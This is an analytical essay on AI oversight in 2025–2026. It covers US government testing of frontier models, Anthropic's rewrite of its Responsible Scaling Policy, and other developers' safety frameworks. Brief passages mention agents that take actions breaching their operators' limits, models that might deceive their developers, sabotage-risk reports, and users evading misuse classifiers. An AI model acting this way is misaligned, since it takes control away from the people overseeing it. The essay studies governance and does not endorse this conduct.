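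At the end of June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. At a closed meeting on 4 August, the White House showed the companies the finished voluntary testing framework that the June order had called for. According to 高, it told them that it would not seek such tests of open-weight models for the time being. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September.

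Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the arrangement amounts to soft compliance. The programme is voluntary in name, but a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators complained in a letter that companies needed clear public rules instead of shifting orders from the White House. Clearance before release therefore exists in the United States, but only for some closed models, and developers cannot look up the standard they have to meet.

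These weeks in June are strong evidence that a government can stop a powerful model. Anthropic shut down two of its best products on the day the letter arrived, a clearer case of a changed decision than anything in the British record. That counts against Yudkowsky's item 4, since one department held back a leading developer with a letter. A rival then accepted a limit too. The rival's case may be stronger evidence, because the administration already disliked Anthropic and lost little politically by stopping it.

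But the letter was about keeping hacking tools from foreigners, and nothing in it would have prevented Anthropic from training a stronger model in the meantime. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. Access came back after the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressured the Commerce Department. With different advisers, the model might have stayed online or been kept off for a year.

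### Testers without a director

Meanwhile, CAISI was losing what independence it had. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been running the centre in addition to his own job.

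In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The ban may not cover everything, since NIST has listed a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. But if CAISI could publish only the faults of Chinese models, it would be of little use to Americans who want to know whether American products are safe. By November officials had asked the staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics told AP that the White House might soften the findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

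CAISI is short of money. Its annual allocation is still $10 million, the same as the institute's first budget, although models have become much more capable and expensive to test. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. It also reported that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people. They include Paul Christiano, one of Yudkowsky's first critics and now the centre's head of AI safety.

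The staff have kept working. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers who lose control of their AI agents, including how to shut the agents down and when to notify the government. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without anyone's instruction, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits. This is close to what Yudkowsky worries about, and it goes beyond misuse by criminals and foreign states, which is the main focus of the centre's mission.

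The same month, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale built it under a partnership with the institute that began in February 2025. It tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The work is useful, but developers are free to ignore it, and Trump prefers that they police themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that on 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed an accord promising internal controls and outside audits, and that he described the accord as morally binding.

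### The network of institutes

The American change of purpose also spread abroad. In November 2024 the Biden administration hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with members from nine countries and the European Union. The members wanted to agree on how to test models so that they could interpret one another's results. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American bodies did, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It still works on testing methods, and NIST has publicised the network's list of good practices and open questions in measurement.

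Shared methods are worth having, and governments that disagree about regulation can still cooperate on them. But the network has no say over who gets to examine a model. In September the White House asked that new models be kept from the British at first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Britain is the Americans' closest partner in this field, so other members can hardly expect better treatment.

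### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A dispute over military uses shows what may happen to a company that insists on its own limits. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. MeriTalk noted in May that the department had recently made deals with other large technology firms.

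In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

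This is bad news for anyone who hopes that restraint by careful companies will spread. The government added its own penalty to the competitive loss in Yudkowsky's items 4 and 5. The majority's reasoning is also awkward for safety, because a developer must be able to change a model after delivery to repair a dangerous flaw. But Anthropic kept to its limits and went to court, where it won one of two cases. A company that had drawn its limits only for show would probably have given way sooner.

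### The NSA and codebreaking

The NSA, by contrast, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, The New York Times reported in early December 2026. Both companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in methods now in use. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director said publicly that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but that they expected criminals and hostile states to get similar capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

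The companies answered in a joint statement on 5 December that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that they will not publish their methods and plan to move their own systems to other cryptography by mid-2027. They did not announce a pause, and wrote, "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries." AFP (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, took this to mean that the research was continuing.

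In that sentence, the companies make the point of Yudkowsky's item 4 in their own words. The companies may well be right about codebreaking, where defenders need to know which systems to replace. Still, the two rivals shared dangerous findings with the government and kept them from the public, which is more than Yudkowsky's item 26 would lead one to expect. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likened the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. Officials asked for restraint when a discovery threatened the state's own secrets, and they could ask quickly because they already worked with both companies. But Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance would have restrained the government itself, and the Pentagon punished the company for them.

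### What survived

The testing has continued after the end of the order that created it, through two changes of name and under a president who promised to deregulate. It now covers five developers, up from two. The administration revoked the duty to share test results in January 2025, but by the spring of 2026 it was seeking early access to new models. Any American government will therefore probably want somebody to examine frontier models, whatever it thinks of regulation, because their ability to attack computer systems is now a problem for the government itself.

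The institute survived, but keeping it demanded little of the government and nothing of companies. The White House also removed a director and suppressed the assessments with few visible consequences beyond questions from Congress. Officials' priorities for the testing have changed with the politics, from general safety under Biden to competition with China in 2025 and cyber defence in 2026. If the next alarming result is that a model deceives its developers, the testers may find it, but the officials who decide how to respond may be focused on other concerns.

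Four senators, two from each party, introduced a bill in February 2026 to write CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version cleared a committee in 2024. In June the House science committee advanced its own bill, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, and Transformer found that it would raise the centre's funding to $20 million. Some members had wanted an amount closer to the $100 million in an earlier draft, but a House rule on spending ceilings blocked them. Such a law would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but developers could still decline to show it a model.

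## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its pause commitment

Neither the British nor the American institute can order a developer to hold a model back, so most restraint since 2022 has had to come from developers. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's public policy on which safeguards it must have ready if its models have certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's policy contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing stronger models if the safeguards were not ready.

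Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. It argued that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals set the pace, which is close to Yudkowsky's argument in items 4 and 5. But it kept the safeguards it had already built, and by then lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had copied parts of the policy.

### How the policy worked

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR thought wide adoption would make a catastrophe considerably less likely, but it did not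 expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

Version 1.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2023) covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic graded the safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. It left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about what such models could do.

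By May 2025 the policy had reached version 2.2, the last before the rewrite. That version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has four capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have ready |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic scientific training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
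| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 protection, still unwritten |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Speed up AI development dramatically, to about two years' progress in one | At least ASL-4 security |

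Anthropic checked its models against these thresholds in four steps:

1. Staff compared a new model with the last one they had fully tested. They began a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements.
2. In the full assessment, they tested versions without safety training, as a thief might use them, and tried to show that the model fell well short of every threshold.
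3. If they could not show this, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.
4. If the stronger safeguards were not ready, the company had to find temporary measures that protected equally well. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

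The third step put the burden of proof on Anthropic, since doubt alone was enough to require more protection. The company expected that it would rarely have to withdraw or delete a model.

### How binding it was

Anthropic presented the pause as a serious obligation. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to proposals from the British government, called the promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally. Under version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic would pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", as quoted in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

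The policy also had a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards if rivals do not match them. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), trace how the clause widened in version 2.0, from October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it used the clause, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

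The change mattered a good deal because it made the clause easier to invoke. The first wording required a bad actor and an emergency, while the second required only a dangerously careless competitor, and Anthropic itself would decide whether there was one. In version 2.2, the clause was in a footnote.

No outsider could enforce the rest of the policy either. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic set up to oversee the company.

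Many people nevertheless understood the promise as firm, partly because Anthropic's staff described it that way. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it was later tempted to break its commitments. Hubinger answered that he had only defended the clarity of the conditions and had never denied that Anthropic might change them.

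### What the policy did while in force

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest models fell below the CBRN-3 threshold. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' prompts and the main model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. To make the model weights harder to steal, Anthropic focused on limiting how much data can leave its systems.

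In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long personal defence of the rewrite, Karnofsky (2026) credits the policy with much of this. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without this policy or one very like it. Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy required them. The classifiers also needed cooperation from people across the company who had other work to do. Engineers had to build them into the products and keep them cheap to run, someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and the partners who sell Anthropic's models had to run them too.

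Anthropic has not published a figure for the resources this required, but called the costs to its operations "reasonable" when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.2 assumed that ASL-3 security would take roughly 5–10% of employees. Karnofsky is unsure whether the work on misuse deserved as much effort as it got, and worries that the focus on preventing weight theft drew effort away from duller kinds of security. He is an insider with a policy to defend, but his account of its success is more believable because he also volunteers these doubts.

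Anthropic also relaxed requirements as they came due. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May, shortly before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard. The old standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to guard against. The new one excluded the employees best placed to steal a model: every insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

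Anthropic argued that a bioweapons disaster was more likely to come from many users who knew how to evade the safeguards than from a single theft. This is plausible, but Karnofsky also writes that preventing theft by the company's own sophisticated technical staff would have been unrealistic in the time available, so Anthropic moved the standard at least partly towards what it could manage.

Something similar happened with the AI R&D-4 threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that a crossing was getting harder to rule out with confidence and the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, much as the threshold would have required, and removed the threshold two weeks later.

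### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Withdraw the model or pause training | No general duty to pause |
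| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own requirement at the higher thresholds | A recommendation to the industry |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic starts from a lower level and goes higher only in certain cases |
| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when a model comes out | A Risk Report every 3–6 months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
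| Outside review | A yearly check that the company followed its procedures | The same, plus a review of some Risk Reports |

Anthropic has in effect reversed the competitor clause. It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it must wait until it can too. The first promise therefore lapses if a single rival is close behind, and the second if a single rival with such a model is careless. Anthropic will seldom have good evidence of either kind, because companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. Karnofsky himself thinks that both the benefits and the drawbacks of these clauses are small.

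The Risk Reports are more substantial. They cover all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that add significant risk, and they must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the dangers. If that explanation depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report. Karnofsky expects the prospect of public embarrassment to discourage the company from weakening its safeguards. After Anthropic described its safeguards in a public report in 2025, colleagues who wanted to loosen them often heard that the company would have to explain the change in the next report.

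The Roadmap is a list of public goals, such as keeping central records of all important AI development and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic grades its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

When Anthropic uses outside reviewers, they see an almost complete Risk Report and may publish criticism of it. They must have no financial interest in the company. But a review is required only when a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. Karnofsky defends this high threshold by arguing that hardly anyone has experience with such reviews and that an unfair reviewer could do real damage, though he concedes that it should ideally be lower. Anthropic voluntarily began a trial review of its first report.

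### The updates since

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could still pause if it saw fit. The same day, Anthropic announced that it had met two Roadmap goals by launching some ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on how long it keeps data. Version 3.2 modestly tightened the policy by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

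Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, now requires the company to say so when it cuts something from a public Risk Report. But only a group of at least 200 employees has to receive the complete text, which previously went to all staff with regular clearance.

The update also changed the threshold for automated AI research for the second time since February. A model now crosses it if the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, if models normally gain a factor of 9 in a year from more computing power and better algorithms, a doubled pace means a factor of about 81 in a year. The second test would not be met if AI tools were doing much of the work but the pace stayed level because other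 sources of progress were shrinking.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since Anthropic wants to detect runaway improvement and not just useful tools. But compulsory review and both promises to delay depend on this threshold, because a model counts as highly capable only when it crosses it. Since the threshold is so hard to define, Anthropic will also find it hard to know when a model has crossed it.

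### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons that reinforce each other. First, tests had turned out to be much less conclusive than it expected in 2023. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Even a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels. Anthropic cited a study in which RAND, an American research institute, judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

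Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for refusing to do so. It described the underlying difficulty as a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

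Karnofsky had argued for the change since February 2025, and his main complaint is about incentives. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 thresholds within two years. Declaring that they had would have forced the company to stop or slow down, perhaps for years, and he saw little benefit to anyone else. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but he wanted people to be able to report a high risk without endangering the company.

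This is a serious point against any rule under which a company judges itself, but it doesn't mean the penalty has to be dropped. Anthropic could instead have tried to give the judgement to somebody who loses nothing when a model crosses the line. Karnofsky would presumably answer that no suitable judge existed yet, which is also his reason for delaying compulsory outside review.

### Whether a lone pause would have helped

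Karnofsky denies that pausing the industry was ever a core aim of these policies. He also rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. This resembles Yudkowsky's remark in item 4 about developers who disdain all talk of safety. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic stopped now to raise an alarm, it would look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He does think a lone pause could be right in other circumstances, and has privately written down what they might be.

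Williams and Freund, of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, see more value in a pause. They argue that it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release will not, in their view, have the same effect. Mowshowitz adds that when the most safety-minded company declares cooperation hopeless, others become less willing to make sacrifices for cooperation.

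No developer has tried pausing alone, so both sides are guessing how rivals and governments would react. Anthropic's guess is the more convenient one for itself. It may still be right, but item 4 is a prediction about how developers behave, and a developer that acts on it helps make it true.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had to choose between its promise and a product. He objects that people had relied on the promise. Some based career choices on it, and employees used it to dismiss critics. He does not claim that Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would. He concludes that Anthropic now has only intentions and should stop using the word "commitment". He quotes Yudkowsky, who had never believed in the policy and asked only that people "not always be surprised in the same direction".

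Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy and that he had expected large changes. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. Drake Thomas, another employee, prefers version 3.0 but wrote that much of the original text, and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He said this showed poor judgement, including his own.

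Version 3.0 went well beyond the exception in version 2. Anthropic can say in its defence that version 2 already contained the wider competitor clause in its footnotes, but that clause covered only a rival that was itself about to pass a threshold without proper safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may reach a threshold first and carry on, unless it has a clear lead or all its rivals are careful.

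Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They point out that the update did not lower any existing safeguard. But they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything like the Risk Reports, and that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work. They think Anthropic could at least have promised minimum staff or funding for the Roadmap goals.

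The critics' sharpest point is that a company that believes restraint is safe only through joint action should be campaigning hard for rules that bind everyone. In their view, Anthropic was doing less than this reasoning called for. Several commenters on LessWrong agreed, and one wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to declare publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Another replied that Risk Reports and outside review are themselves a way of promoting stronger laws. By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was proposing legislation to regulate the pace of the whole industry, which is closer to what the critics had asked for.

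### What the case shows about restraint

The policy did alter Anthropic's decisions. It led the company to build safeguards that annoyed customers and took up busy people's time. Those safeguards have outlasted the pause commitment that produced them, and Anthropic has undertaken to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do. The policy also helped bring about laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish similar frameworks. But Karnofsky observes that lawmakers have not come close to requiring a pause or particular ambitious safeguards. They required what companies were already doing, and such laws are much easier to pass.

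The expectation of competition was enough to end Anthropic's promise to pause. The company withdrew it before any rival had forced the choice, at a time when Mowshowitz considered Anthropic arguably in the lead. The withdrawal took a year of internal argument and lost the company some trust, but no regulator or court had any say. The incentive behind it is the one described in items 4 and 5, and nothing in version 3.0 removes that incentive. The failure to keep such a promise therefore looks entrenched for a company acting alone, while the failure to build moderately expensive safeguards was correctable. The withdrawal gives readers who already doubted the promise little reason to change their minds, since they expected it.

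Later events in 2026 complicate this a little. Within two months of the rewrite, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.0 had a threshold for cyberattacks, so the company's most conspicuous act of restraint that year was a decision made at the time rather than the result of an existing rule. Mowshowitz had written that he placed more hope in such decisions than in promises about later ones. In June, the Commerce Department's letter took two Anthropic models offline in a day, whereas the pause commitment had not taken any offline in more than two years.

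Whether version 3.0 was a sensible revision or a failure of self-restraint depends on what Anthropic does when a safeguard becomes expensive. The revision would look sensible if Anthropic delayed or restricted a model after identifying a high risk in a Risk Report, changed its plans in response to outside reviewers, and kept its classifiers after a rival had dropped theirs. It would look like a failure if Anthropic repeatedly reported high risks and released the models anyway because others were doing so, or if it kept rewriting thresholds just as its models approached them. Meeting goals such as launching a research project is too easy to show which it was. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time and the pause does the company real harm.

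## Other developers' safety frameworks and whether they were followed

By March 2025, within eighteen months of Anthropic's policy, eleven other developers had published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI (METR, 2025). This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky's complaint in item 42 that even pretend plans are rare. Whether these plans are more than pretend depends on what the companies did when following them was inconvenient.

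### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, the Biden administration announced the first joint commitments, made by seven companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies voluntarily promised to test their models with outside help before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, and publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new models. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments did not set a level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

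OpenAI (2023) did set such levels in its Preparedness Framework, released in a trial version that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. A few days later, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a meeting of governments and companies in Seoul, and four more signed afterwards. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Anthropic had made its pause commitment alone, but Meta, xAI and most other leading Western developers had now promised much the same. On paper, this was progress on the collective action problem in items 4 and 5.

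The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Google DeepMind published its second version a week before the summit, according to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). xAI had only a draft ready and promised a final version within three months. It released its Grok 4 model in July without a final version, and the finished framework, xAI (2025), is dated 20 August, six months after the summit deadline.

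Some signatories of the Seoul commitments never published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, found none from Mistral, the leading French developer, or from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Williams and Freund counted twelve frameworks in early 2026, the same number METR had counted a year earlier. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other leading Chinese developers, never signed the commitments.

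Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, but the company has not published any thresholds for its own models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics".

### What four companies promise

Companies often rewrite their safety frameworks. The five main Western frameworks that the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed in November 2025 all dated from April 2025 or later, and four of the five companies had replaced theirs by July 2026. The table compares the texts of the OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks as of mid-2026.

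| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Meta (April 2026) | xAI (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | "High", such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and "Critical", such as fully automated AI research | Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with some lower warning levels | "High" if release could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, "Critical" if development alone could | Any risk that xAI judges unacceptable, with no figures |
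| **Action** | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Bring the risk down to an acceptable level before release | High: release only with tested safeguards. Critical: continue development only if risks are acceptable | Develop and release only if risks are acceptable |
| **Who decides** | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Unspecified |
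| **Can rivals' conduct loosen it?** | Yes, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Yes, because rivals' weaker safeguards count in judging the added risk | No such clause in the thresholds, but Meta compares its models with outside ones | No such clause |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives the plainest instruction to halt development when a model reaches a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks by itself. If an OpenAI model could do the same, the company would have to halt its development or explain why the model did not quite meet the definition, and words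 such as "many" and "hardened" are vague enough to allow such an explanation.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires less. If a model could help attackers, the company must have safeguards against misuse only before releasing it externally. It can keep using the model internally and developing it further if it considers the weights secure enough. The rules for models that speed up AI research also cover risky internal uses, but they don't require safeguards against misbehaviour for further development.

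Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the most specific about tests. Meta provisionally treats a model as high-risk if, given ten attempts at each task, it solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category. On one test of dangerous biology questions, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards. Figures like these are useful because outsiders can check them. But the 40% threshold is low, since a model could pass while answering unsafely in up to 60% of those attempts.

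All four companies leave the decision to insiders. Meta's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the laboratory that builds its most advanced models. OpenAI's leaders, though overseen by a board committee, can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove this power. A GovAI researcher who reviewed the Google text in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* complained that it doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when colleagues disagree.

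The competitor clauses also differ. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases high-risk AI (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*). Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

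Google DeepMind reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if a similar public model has few safeguards. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way in version 2.0 of its policy. If every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard, which is the problem the Seoul commitments were supposed to solve.

### What the studies measured

The largest academic comparison of frameworks is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit. It scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%, so the companies could improve a good deal by borrowing from each other. The most common gaps included the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable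 risk and of a clear point at which to pause development. The study graded documents rather than behaviour, which can be better or worse than a company's policy requires.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

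The study shows that most companies had given the public no way to check whether they had kept this promise. It doesn't show that the eleven companies with zeros left their weights unprotected. A company with strong but secret security would also get zero, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security.

The *AI Safety Index* is broader and more recent. Its July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The institute then averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

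| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The experts' comments on testing are the most direct evidence of whether companies do what they promise. They found that no company had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using its model widely before outsiders finished testing it. Two years after the Seoul summit, the institute recorded Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially in effect, by the companies' own account, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still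 in progress.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information, cannot verify what companies tell it, and cannot judge how well they protect their model weights. It also did not fix how much each indicator counts, so two experts could grade the same evidence quite differently. The institute is not neutral either, since one indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. These are only two of 37 indicators, but a company could reasonably object to losing marks for either. Given these limits, large gaps between companies are more informative than small ones.

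### Two models without safety reports

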